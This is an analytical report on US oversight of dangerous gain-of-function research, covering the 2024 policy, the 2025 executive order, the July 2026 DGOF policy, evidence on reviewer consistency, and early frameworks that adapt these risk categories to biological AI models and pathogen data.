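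Like the earlier funding policies, the 2024 policy did not bind companies that took no federal life-sciences money. In Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024), Epstein said he was not sure whether companies did this kind of work, but it would be largely unregulated if they did. Besides new laws or regulations, he suggested pressure from liability insurers. Purely computational research fell outside both categories, though the policy encouraged institutions to review it voluntarily.

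Parker's main doubt was whether the government would implement, fund and enforce the policy properly. He had some reason to worry, because under the policy agencies were to phase in site inspections, or check that another body had carried them out, only "subject to appropriations and authorities".

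## What replaced the 2024 policy in 2026, and why was its agent list dropped?

Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy but never had to apply it. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Until then, agencies were to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (DGOF).

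### Fourteen months between policies

The order defined DGOF research without naming any organism. To qualify, a project had to seek or achieve one of seven outcomes and be capable of "significant societal consequences". The definition was loosely drafted and did not specify that the consequences had to be harmful. Another sentence described DGOF research as work that makes an agent more pathogenic or transmissible, although the seven outcomes also included drug resistance and escape from detection.

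The order did not revoke the 2024 policy, but two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for applying it. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) says the order's definitions superseded those instructions. Harvard Medical School gave its researchers the same interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that, as of May 9, no other agency had told grant recipients what to do. The agriculture department issued a notice in June.

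The status of the older rules was less clear. The 2024 policy would have replaced them when it took effect, but it never did. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service described the 2024 policy as "blocked" and could not say whether the older policies still governed the research it would have covered. The July 2026 policy replaced all of them, so the question no longer matters for new projects. For the 14 months before that, the best reading is that the 2024 policy formally existed but NIH did not apply it. The order's suspension applied regardless of the older rules' status, and NIH searched its grants for projects to pause.

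OSTP missed its deadline of September 2, 2025, by more than ten months. The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, and officials released it on July 28.

### What agencies may not fund

The U.S. Government's new policy keeps the order's two-part test with two changes. The consequences must now be negative, and research also counts if it has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes. Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research anywhere in the world. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such work. Under P3CO and the 2024 policy, officials could approve even the riskiest projects after a review.

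A related category, potential DGOF research, covers projects that "could potentially result in" one of the same outcomes and that meet the same test of consequences. An agency may fund these projects only after the government-wide review body has confirmed that they are not DGOF research. The review should take no more than 90 days where practicable, or 30 days if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the work is either critical to national security or necessary in a declared health or agricultural emergency.

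Officials call this body an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up, its members include officials, and the agency still makes the funding decision. S. 854, a Senate bill introduced before the policy, would instead create a statutory board within the executive branch to review high-risk projects.

Before the body considers a project, the researchers must write a plan that changes the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place. The policy adds that this is not a plan for carrying out "DGOF or potential DGOF research", which is puzzling because only potential DGOF projects need such a plan. Perhaps officials meant that by the end of review, a project should have changed so much that it belongs in neither class. If so, the review is mainly meant to remove the risk before work is approved.

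The test of consequences covers substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The harm may also come from an "information hazard", knowledge that could itself do damage. Because the policy has no separate DURC category, this phrase now covers much of the older concern about someone misusing published results.

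None of this gives reviewers a threshold for how severe the consequences must be. Officials defined "significant" negative consequences as "substantially" negative ones, which is no more specific.

### The seven outcomes go back to 2012

The 2026 policy replaces the two sets of outcomes used in 2024 with the 2012 list of seven, which it takes from the executive order. The wording is almost the same as in 2012, but a few of the changes matter.

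The 2026 outcome includes re-creating any extinct agent, not just a listed one. A federally funded project to re-create horsepox would therefore meet it, and reviewers would have to argue only about the consequences. But the 2024 policy also covered using or transferring an extinct pandemic virus that already exists in a laboratory, such as the 1918 influenza virus, while the 2026 outcome refers only to "generating or reconstituting" one. It is unclear whether growing more of an existing stock counts as generating it. If it does not, the new policy is narrower than the 2024 policy on this point.

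The outcome on immunity no longer excludes work with a clinical or agricultural justification. It now refers to disrupting a "beneficial" immune response. Under a footnote that applies to all seven outcomes, reviewers are to weigh the potential contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the potential harm. The footnote makes the definition harder to use, because two projects with the same expected result could fall on different sides of the ban if one of them might lead to a better vaccine.

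Officials also corrected the order's treatment of susceptibility. The order had covered only research that makes people more vulnerable to an agent, and the policy adds animals and plants. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of research societies, still lists only "a human host population".

Another footnote places mirror organisms under the first outcome, which is enhancing harmful consequences. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. A list of known pathogens could not have included them, but officials still thought it wise to name them.

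### "Substantial risk" and "could potentially result"

Projects classified as DGOF research cannot be funded, while those classified as potential DGOF research only need review. Officials defined neither "substantial risk" nor "could potentially result".

They did define a similar phrase, "has the potential", in almost the same words as the 2024 policy's "reasonably anticipated": experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. If that definition also governs "could potentially result", the threshold for review is about where it was in 2024, and "substantial risk" must lie above it. If it does not, "could potentially" might cover anything technically possible, and a great many outcomes are technically possible in microbiology. The first reading is more sensible, and *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*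 (Baer, 2026), a law-firm analysis that Mondaq republished, appears to adopt it. Baer also calls the distinction between the two classes "critical" and advises institutions to develop defensible procedures for drawing it.

Suppose a laboratory wants to learn how barn fever, the invented livestock virus, causes disease. The researchers do not want to make it spread more easily, but specialists put the chance of that at about 10 percent. Under the 2024 standard, reviewers would probably call 10 percent non-trivial. If barn fever had been on the list and the results were open to serious misuse, the project would have gone ahead with a plan to reduce the risk. Under the 2026 policy, a reviewer who considers 10 percent substantial must treat the project as banned, while a colleague who agrees on every scientific fact but does not consider 10 percent substantial can send it for review.

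As in 2024, the definition does not tell reviewers to accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater.

A project that "seeks" greater transmissibility meets that part of the definition even if it will almost certainly fail. A project can also become DGOF research by accident, because the definition covers work that "achieves" the outcome even if the researchers neither intended nor foresaw it.

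The policy allows penalties for failing to "recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research, so a scientist who misjudges a result in good faith could be penalized. An agency may also treat one grant recipient's violation as a violation by the whole institution. A cautious university might therefore refer many doubtful projects for review, or advise its scientists not to propose them.

### Three projects under three policies

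Particular projects show where dropping the list makes a difference. In the table, "open" means reasonable reviewers could reach different answers from the text.

| Project | 2012 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study intended to produce drug resistance in HIV or the tuberculosis bacterium | Not covered: neither is listed | Not covered: both are off the Category 1 list, and resistance is not a Category 2 outcome | Meets the resistance outcome if the drug is clinically useful. Open: whether the consequences are significant. If so, banned |
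| Seasonal flu strain altered to grow better for vaccine production | Not covered: seasonal flu is not listed | Normally not covered, unless researchers expect a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Open: whether better growth in production counts as a change in host range or tropism. Probably fails the test of consequences if the strain is weak in people |
| Study intended to make barn fever spread faster between herds, when barn fever is unlisted | Not covered: unlisted | Not covered: unlisted, and no threat to people | Banned: the study seeks greater transmissibility and could devastate farming |

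The barn fever study is the best argument for the change, because the danger is the same whether or not the virus is on a list, and only the 2026 policy accounts for that danger.

The resistance study is much harder to judge. Scientists study resistance to learn which treatments will keep working, which matters especially for diseases such as HIV and tuberculosis. A laboratory strain that resists one drug but responds to several others might pose little danger outside the building, but a strain that resisted every available treatment would be more dangerous. The policy does not require reviewers to compare the new strain with resistant strains already circulating among patients, though a sensible reviewer would. Each laboratory now has to decide whether the consequences could be significant, a question officials had settled in 2024 for nearly all such work by leaving both pathogens off the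 list. If the laboratory decides they could be, the review body cannot approve the study, because the study is designed to produce resistance.

The ban should not apply to the vaccine strain, but it is less clear which part of the policy excludes it. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products" and countermeasures, but it does not define "essential" or exempt such work from review. Manufacturers routinely want strains that grow well, and a virus adapted to the cells in which a company grows it has, in a literal sense, changed which cells it infects. The 2024 guidance used worked examples to address this kind of project, and agencies could do the same under the new policy.

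### A list of countries instead of organisms

Officials dropped the list of agents but called for a list of foreign countries, institutions and individuals "of concern". Agencies may not fund any life-sciences research in a listed country, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. The Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of state, agriculture and health must draw up the list and review it at least once a year.

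This rule works like the select agent list, except that it lists partners and places instead of pathogens. A study comparing two diagnostic tests for barn fever would be ineligible for federal money if it took place in a country of concern, even though it meets none of the seven outcomes. The policy's exemption for purely computational work also does not apply if an entity of concern takes part. Once officials publish the names, a grant officer can apply the rule without knowing any biology, an advantage it shares with agent lists.

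The order gave only China as an example of a country of concern. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* notes that the administration had applied the term in an April 2025 measure on research data to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The list under the new policy may differ.

For countries outside the list, the policy relies on judgement. If research there could reasonably threaten health, safety or security, the funding agency must assess the threat and decide whether local oversight meets American standards.

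### Why officials dropped the agent list

The administration has given little argument for dropping the list. The order directed OSTP to "clearly define the scope of covered research" and did not mention lists, though its own definition did not use one. The July policy announces the shift to a risk-based approach in a single sentence. The health department came closest to giving a reason when it said that oversight should focus on the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens", in a statement reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A U.S. Government summary adds that the policy turns several "complex and subjective" policies into "a single, clear standard".

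The first of these reasons is sound. Scientific advisers had complained for two decades that agent lists left too much out, and in 2023 the government's biosecurity board recommended DURC review for research with any pathogen. The administration may also have been thinking of the coronavirus research in Wuhan. The order blames NIH for funding life-sciences research in China and cites Covid-19 as a warning, and the 15-agent list had included no coronaviruses. This is an inference, since the order does not link the Wuhan research to the decision to drop the list.

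The claim about clarity is less convincing. There is now one standard, but removing the agent list took out the least subjective part of the old standards and left only tests that need judgement.

Bhattacharya defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal* by comparing it to the approach of Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. In Bhattacharya's account, Fermi went ahead only after calculating that the reaction had zero chance of blowing up the city. Bhattacharya argued that federally funded biologists will now take the same care. The comparison explains why officials want the assessment done first, but nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for a virus.

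The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes essays for the campaign group Biosafety Now, makes a fuller case for the policy. He argues that no number of lists can anticipate everything biologists will be able to do, so uncertain cases should go to a panel. He also approves of having principal investigators make the first judgement, because they know their own science better than any programme officer in Washington. The paperwork would at least make them stop and think, which he believes they have had too little reason to do for 20 years. He welcomes the end of federal money for experiments like the H5N1 studies of 2011.

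### Objections from researchers

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories so broadly that stopping the research they cover would weaken the response to future outbreaks. It called the difference between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written" and noted that the policy combines broad definitions with high penalties.

Wain-Hobson dismisses the complaint that the categories are too broad by noting that the Fink committee drew up most of them in 2004. But the committee proposed them as reasons for review and declined to ban any. Its work therefore supports the administration's choice of outcomes but counts against using them as a prohibition.

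Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research. Wain-Hobson asks why NIH would want to discourage work that it pays for. That is a fair reply to a claim about motive, and Gronvall offers no evidence of that motive in the passage he quotes. But an undefined threshold and a possible five-year loss of funding could discourage research even if nobody intended them to.

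Hospital specialists raised more practical doubts. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argues that ending this research removes a way to prepare for threats before they reach patients. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asks which gap in existing safeguards another committee is supposed to fill. The barn fever case is one example of such a gap. Neither Salehi nor Doran names a study that the policy would stop, and the number of such studies won't be known until agencies begin to apply it.

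Some independent evidence supports the view that the research has value. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that modifying potential pandemic pathogens had advanced knowledge of how they infect people, spread and cause disease. The finding does not show that the knowledge was worth the risk, or that safer methods could not have produced it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed parts of the 2025 order as protection against misuse but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

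Most of these objections concern the ban and its vague boundary. A government could drop the agent list and still let reviewers approve a risky project, as the 2023 advice would have done, or keep a list and ban certain work on the listed agents. The administration widened the definition and raised the penalty in the same document, so critics of one change have usually ended up attacking both.

### Deadlines for putting the policy into practice

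Much of what is unclear in the policy depends on guidance that the funding agencies must write. The deadlines below are counted from July 20.

| Deadline | Who must act | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | Funding agencies | The single review body, which then writes its own charter, procedures and criteria |
| November 17, 2026 | Funding agencies | Guidance for research institutions |
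| November 17, 2026 | Director of National Intelligence and three secretaries | The list of countries, institutions and people of concern |
| January 16, 2027 | Research institutions | A review committee, a named contact for DGOF research, and annual training |
| January 16, 2027 | Departments and agencies | New compliance terms in every life-sciences grant and contract |

No public announcement of the review body, the guidance or the list of entities has come to light. The agencies may still have met the deadlines, since they could have set up the body or finished drafts without publicity. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described flagged projects as paused. Under the NIH notice of July 28, the suspension ends only when both the guidance and the review system are in place.

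The policy is inconsistent about when agencies must issue guidance and which institutions need a review committee. One passage gives agencies 120 days and another gives them 180, though NIH has said it is working to the shorter period. Infection Control Today reports that the policy takes effect in mid-November, which matches the 120-day deadline, but the policy itself sets no single starting date. One section requires a review committee only at institutions that propose or support research with the potential for DGOF, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-sciences money. Only the second section would require a small college that teaches biology on a federal grant to have a committee of five experts.

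Even if the guidance arrived on time, institutions would have two months to train staff and set up committees before the January deadline. The 2014 and 2024 policies each allowed a year.

The order also set a deadline of November 1, 2025, for a strategy on research without federal funding and a proposal for any new laws the strategy required. The July 2026 policy assigns the subject to a working group that will explore it.

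## How consistently are outcome categories applied, and at what cost?

The July 2026 policy relies on reviewers to predict outcomes and judge their consequences, with no agent list to limit which research they consider. The most direct way to measure how often reviewers agree would be to have several of them assess the same proposals independently and compare their answers. The federal audits, workshop and survey questions described below instead counted cases or asked people about the rules, so they show where reviewers had trouble but not how often they agreed.

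### Counting the projects

The 2012 DURC policy required funding agencies to tell the White House how many projects met each of its three tests, and agencies still had to send these figures twice a year in 2024. Comparing the totals across agencies would give a rough check on how consistently they apply the tests. In January 2026, however, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the health department's agencies shared the results of these reviews with other officials but not with the public.

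NIH officials told the auditors that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the listed agents. The yearly figures overlap because many projects run for several years. They also reflect only the first of the policy's three tests, the one that needs the least judgement.

Public figures show that the health department reviewed only four projects under P3CO, the review process introduced in 2017 for work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) gives more detail on the first three, which all involved influenza. Two of those were left over from the 2014 funding pause, so NIH had referred only one new proposal in almost five years.

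All three came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this work. CDC had received no requests to fund such research, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not funded any. The P3CO definition was therefore almost untested outside one institute, and there is little evidence on whether different agencies would have applied it the same way.

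NIH had identified 21 projects or awards with experiments covered by the 2014 pause. P3CO set a higher threshold for danger and exempted surveillance and vaccine work, so the drop from 21 to four does not show that officials became careless.

It is also unclear how many projects researchers changed or withdrew instead of going through review. When NIAID's committee decided that a proposal needed the department's review, the researchers could proceed with the review, remove the work in question or submit a new proposal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department released no figures on projects that were referred and then withdrawn. If a scientist dropped a dangerous experiment to avoid review, the policy arguably worked, but the published count would be the same as if officials had never noticed the experiment.

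### What GAO found about "reasonably anticipated"

P3CO required funding agencies to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, but it did not specify how likely that result had to be. GAO concluded in 2023 that the wording allowed subjective and inconsistent referrals. The department's review group could consider only what a funding agency sent it, so nobody above the agency could correct a mistaken decision not to refer a proposal.

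The auditors interviewed nine experts and an organisation representing biosafety officers. One expert said some people might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Officials at the health department and CDC agreed that the definition was open to interpretation and that more clarity would help. NIH officials disagreed and called the criteria well defined.

NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance, which told staff to err on the side of inclusion. Staff following it would probably refer, for example, an experiment with a 30 percent chance of producing an enhanced pathogen, which they would not refer under either of the readings the expert described. GAO inferred from the existence of the guidance that the definition needed clarifying. That is a fair inference, though agencies also write instructions for clear rules.

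GAO acknowledges that the ten interviews cannot represent the field. It also concluded only that the wording permitted inconsistent referrals, not that NIAID had held back a proposal it should have referred.

Outsiders could learn little from the review because the department did not publish its reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials said that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that the department also had to protect researchers' unpublished ideas. GAO accepted these concerns but thought the department could share more without naming anyone. Published decisions might have given funding agencies and universities precedents to follow.

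GAO recommended that the department develop a standard for "reasonably anticipated". The 2024 policy supplied one, a "non-trivial likelihood", but never took effect. GAO still listed its recommendation as unmet in December 2025.

The 2023 audit also found a problem with agent lists. Officials said that making the Covid-19 virus a select agent would have burdened the hospitals testing and treating patients, and the law allowed the requirements to be waived for at most 60 days.

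### Two readings of the Wuhan grant

People can agree on an experiment's result and still classify it differently, as they did in the dispute over NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a US research organisation, for bat coronavirus work in Wuhan. The altered viruses in one study could infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, some argue that the study should have fallen under the 2014 pause and later gone through P3CO review. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the alterations had not made it more transmissible.

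The reply makes a reasonable point that "enhance" implies a comparison with the starting virus. But it relies on what the researchers found, and the pause applied to what they could reasonably have anticipated. A reviewer with only the proposal would have had to estimate the chance that an altered virus would turn out worse than the original. The later result does not settle whether that estimate was sound.

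*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that NIH grant managers had enough doubt at the time about proposed experiments to flag them for a committee of NIH scientists. The managers and the committee eventually decided that the pause did not apply.

GAO had a similar difficulty when it classified published studies itself. Because federal definitions had changed so often, GAO wrote its own for the 2026 report, covering any research that adds, removes or enhances a microbe's traits in a way that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. The auditors counted experiments on a vaccine meant to spread by itself among wild animals and protect them from Ebola. They acknowledged that the experiments had not made Ebola more likely to spread from animals to people, but included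 them because the work made microbes known to infect humans more infectious. Another reader could apply the same definition and exclude these experiments.

### NIH's 2025 search

Because of the May 2025 executive order, NIH had to search its existing grants for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which was a much larger trial of screening by outcome.

NIH described a disagreement over the results in a statement on X, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. The director's office had asked NIAID to identify projects that "could potentially fall under" the definition. NIAID staff did so, but then cut the list to the projects they judged to be DGOF research. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate and said final decisions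 would follow under the new White House policy.

NIAID staff were deciding which projects met the definition, while Memoli wanted every project that might meet it. They could have read the seven outcomes in exactly the same way and still disagreed about which projects to include. The statement does not identify the projects staff had removed or give the reasons.

Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, cites a letter to the White House, obtained by *Science*, in which Memoli flagged an additional 172 awards for potential suspension. The group could not tell how many of them concerned tuberculosis. It counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards affected by the search, more than earlier press reports had suggested. Reviewers had flagged twelve under the order's category for resistance to treatment and escape from detection.

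The group describes the suspended projects as basic research on the tuberculosis bacterium and how it interacts with the immune system, intended to find new targets for drugs and vaccines. This is an advocate's description, and a study with a worthwhile aim can still produce a dangerous strain. Without reading the proposals, an outsider can't tell how many of the 22 awards reviewers should have cleared.

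The awards show how much work an agent list used to save. Tuberculosis was on neither DURC list, so a reviewer applying the 2012 or 2024 test could have cleared all 22 immediately. NIH paused the full list of awards before making final decisions, so the totals of 172 and 22 are evidence of how much research a low threshold for suspicion can interrupt, but neither is a count of dangerous projects.

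In a June 2025 notice, NIH also required grantees to review all their ongoing research, including unfunded collaborations, and said it would not accept requests for exceptions for projects that met the definition. Grantees had 13 days to respond, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. A university with hundreds of grants would have struggled to assess each one carefully in that time.

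### The cost of a pause

By September 2026 the temporary pause had lasted more than a year. A laboratory that loses a grant for a year may have to lay off staff, and a student may need to start a different project. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* warns that NIH's actions could drive researchers out of whole fields, and argues that the paused work was already under close review. The letter is weak evidence of how many people have left, because it makes a prediction and the society represents the scientists affected.

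The lost research is even harder to value. The eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report split evenly on whether gain-of-function research of concern had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. One of the sceptics said that companies develop countermeasures against threats found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation identified in a laboratory may never appear outside it. If experts disagree this much about finished research, estimates of what a cancelled study would have achieved will be very uncertain.

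### What biosafety staff said

In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, on the 2024 policy. They recruited 45 people, including biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists, through professional networks and randomly assigned them to small discussion groups. The transcripts ran to more than 200,000 words. A workshop like this is a good way to find out what confuses people, but it can't measure how common the confusion is, because the participants were invited and heard each other's complaints.

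Participants expected two institutions with the same rules to apply them differently. One worried both about failing to recognise a pathogen with pandemic potential and about a committee member who would see that potential everywhere. Another suggested grading predictions by confidence, as intelligence analysts do, instead of using words like "likely". Several wanted case studies of real projects that explained what had worried officials about each.

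Some of the confusion came from misreading the policy. One participant asked how anyone could define "directly" and "reasonably". Officials had removed "directly" from the definition of DURC, and the policy defined "reasonably anticipated". Another said that researchers on campus changed the host range of low-risk organisms all the time, and feared having to review every *E. coli* project. Category 1 covered only listed agents, so it would have excluded ordinary *E. coli*. A third complained that the policy dealt only with human disease, but its agent list included animal and plant pathogens.

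These mistakes matter because the people who made them had professional reasons to know the policy, which had been public for five months. Better definitions would not have helped someone who had missed the existing ones. The *E. coli* concern makes more sense now than in 2024, because the 2026 policy has no agent list to rule such projects out.

Many complaints were about administrative work. Institutions would have to write plans to reduce risks without being told what a good plan contained, and prepare for inspections without knowing who would conduct them or what the inspectors would check. One participant did not know whether staff would have to go back through about 200 existing protocols. Others pointed out that the government was adding duties without more funding. These accounts include no measure of the burden comparable to the estimate of papers per dollar under the select agent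 rules.

One participant thought a list of agents would help people who needed guidance, but feared that scientists would treat anything off the list as automatically acceptable. Most participants supported the policy's aims and wanted a better version.

Surveys can reach more people, but the answers depend on the questions. *Supplement A. Survey Questions for Biosafety and Biosecurity Professionals* contains 70 questions, on topics including who decides whether a project is covered, how difficult the DURC policy is to administer and whether it reduces risk. None gives respondents a sample project to classify, so they rely on their own reading of the terms. A test of consistency would need to check those readings.

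### Vague wording and self-interest

Investigators are the first to judge their own projects, so inconsistent answers may come from unclear wording or from a wish to avoid review. Confusion should produce errors in both directions, with some people reporting harmless work and others missing dangerous work, while self-interest should mostly produce missed cases.

The evidence about the wording is better. The expert whom GAO quoted described two incompatible readings of "reasonably anticipated", officials in the same department disagreed about whether the phrase was clear, and the Reno participants worried about both kinds of error. None of them was seeking approval for their own project at the time, although NIH officials had some reason to defend a process their agency ran.

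There is less evidence about investigators' motives. A Reno participant predicted that investigators would become "wordsmiths" who describe their work so as to escape review, but the policy in question never took effect, so the prediction can't show how often scientists do this. Gillum and colleagues also cite research by Basbug and colleagues, who found that principal investigators with high status in their institutions often resist safety requirements. That finding concerns laboratory safety in general, so it makes biased self-classification more plausible but doesn't measure it.

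Funding agencies also have an interest in these decisions. White House guidance in 2017 suggested giving P3CO oversight to officials who did not report to the head of the body proposing to fund the research. But NIAID's own committee decided which of its proposals to refer, and a committee of NIH scientists considered whether the pause applied to an NIH grant. In 2025, by contrast, NIH leaders were probably under pressure to pause projects, because after a presidential order against dangerous research they risked more by missing a project that later caused a scandal than by pausing a harmless one.

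Clearer wording would reduce honest disagreement and make self-serving answers harder to defend, but investigators could still leave awkward possibilities out of their proposals. Agent lists are less exposed to this problem because it is harder to hide which organism an experiment uses than to understate what the experiment might do.

The audits planned under the 2026 policy could help separate the two causes if auditors classify each project before they see the investigator's answer. But the policy provides for audits of negative answers, which can reveal only missed cases. To learn whether investigators also report projects that don't qualify, auditors would have to recheck some of the reported projects too.

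## How have these categories been carried over to AI so far?

The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 did not apply to in silico, or purely computational, research. Officials addressed such research briefly in 2024 and again in 2026, but did not require anyone to review an AI model either time. Researchers outside government have gone further by adapting biology's outcome categories and graded safety levels to AI.

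Some of these schemes classify models, meaning particular trained systems, and one classifies training data. Very little of this work classifies AI methods, which are techniques for building, training or using such systems.

### Computation under the biology rules

Section 6.2.2 of the U.S. Government's 2024 policy encouraged institutions, but did not require them, to oversee any in silico project, whoever funded it, that could produce a model "directly enabling the design of a PEPP or a novel biological agent or toxin". Institutions that did so would weigh the project's benefits and risks, decide whether it should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets.

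This was an outcome category, but reviewers would have had to predict what a model could help someone design. That is a step further from disease than predicting what an altered virus would do. The section did not specify how much help counts as "directly enabling" a design.

The U.S. Government's 2026 policy dropped this advice. It states that purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person on the planned federal list. The passage mentions both developing models and using them to design new forms of biological agents. The ban on dangerous outcomes therefore does not cover computational designs, but the list of foreign partners still applies to the researchers who produce them.

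The policy applies to laboratory work when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent from a computed design and the work would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research.

Suppose a team trains a model to predict which changes would help barn fever, the invented livestock virus, spread between herds, then uses the model to design a more transmissible version. The policy prohibits neither step. But if the team applies for a grant to make the virus, the ban applies because the proposed work is meant to increase transmissibility and could devastate farming. The same would be true if the idea had come from an experiment.

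The policy counts bioinformatics as life-sciences research, so a computational biologist seeking federal money probably has to file a negative attestation even if the policy does not prohibit the work.

It is less clear whether a purely computational project could need review as potential DGOF research, but the better reading is that it could not. The definition covers research "with a biological agent", and a sequence in a computer file is neither a microbe nor a component of one.

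The policy counts an information hazard as a possible harm, and a working design for a dangerous virus would clearly be one. Its treatment of designs fits awkwardly with this, because federally funded scientists may compute and publish such a design, while a laboratory that set out to find it by experiment would face the ban. The policy does apply once someone makes the organism, and a defender could argue that a design harms nobody before then. But it applies only to laboratories at institutions that take federal money, and anyone can read a published design.

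The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as an oversight body that will review the technology's use. However, the policy only assigns the group to monitor, sets no deadline, and gives it no power to stop a project.

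Officials did not explain why they left computation out of the ban. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had warned that AI could help malicious people synthesise harmful pathogens. But as Nextgov notes, the administration is also promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission, and this may have made it reluctant to restrict computational research.

### Capabilities of biological AI models

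Biosecurity researchers had already tried to adapt the 2024 policy's outcomes to AI. For each outcome in the policy's two categories, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the capabilities an AI model would need to help bring it about. The table gives a simplified selection.

| Outcome in the 2024 policy | Corresponding capability in an AI model |
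|---|---|
| A pathogen spreads more easily | Designing or modelling changes that increase transmissibility |
| A toxin becomes more poisonous, or a new one appears | Designing toxic molecules or proteins |
| An agent becomes more stable or easier to spread | Modelling stability in the environment; forecasting an epidemic from a pathogen's genome |
| An agent affects different hosts or tissues | Designing changes that let an animal pathogen infect people |
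| An agent becomes harder to detect | Designing sequences that escape diagnostic tests or the screening of DNA orders |
| A pathogen overcomes existing immunity | Designing pathogens that escape immunity |
| Someone makes, uses or transfers a pandemic pathogen | Helping with the laboratory work, or with obtaining the pathogen |

Most rows replace an experiment that produces an effect with a model that can design for that effect. Some go further and cover, for example, models that forecast epidemics from genomes. Health agencies would like to make such forecasts, so a reviewer who treated every such model as hazardous would flag far too many. The full list also names laboratory techniques that generate large amounts of data on traits such as virulence. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that scientists can use these techniques without AI, so the entries describe sources of training data more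 than abilities of a model.

Pannu and colleagues considered basing the tests on lists of pathogens, but they recommend testing what an AI model can do, whatever the pathogen. Biologists increasingly move parts of one organism into another to give it new traits, and a list of whole organisms cannot cover the results in advance. Pannu and colleagues accept that lists set clear boundaries and remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms. They recommend starting the tests with the Category 2 capabilities because a pandemic could do the most harm.

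In May 2025, they considered only one capability on their list, generating viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and scientifically validated. That assessment is probably out of date.

Classifying models has an advantage over classifying experiments because evaluators can test a finished model before its release, whereas a reviewer of a laboratory proposal has to predict the properties of an organism that does not exist yet. But a model may produce a design that looks dangerous and does nothing. Checking whether the design works would require making it in a laboratory, which risks an accident. According to Pannu and colleagues, the US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which measure an ability without requiring anyone to make something dangerous.

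The capabilities are also too general to serve as rules. Pannu and colleagues call them "generic" and say that evaluators must still turn them into standard tests, with thresholds set in advance and a planned response for each threshold. They warn that without concrete measurements, evaluations could be subjective and inconsistent. GAO had criticized the rules for laboratory research on similar grounds.

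### Levels for pathogen data

Developers can't easily build a model that is good at a biological task without relevant data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes classifying the data before developers obtain it, using five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it |
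|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Users with managed access |
| 2 | Host range, stability, crossover into people and similar traits, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
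| 4 | How variants become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass advance screening |

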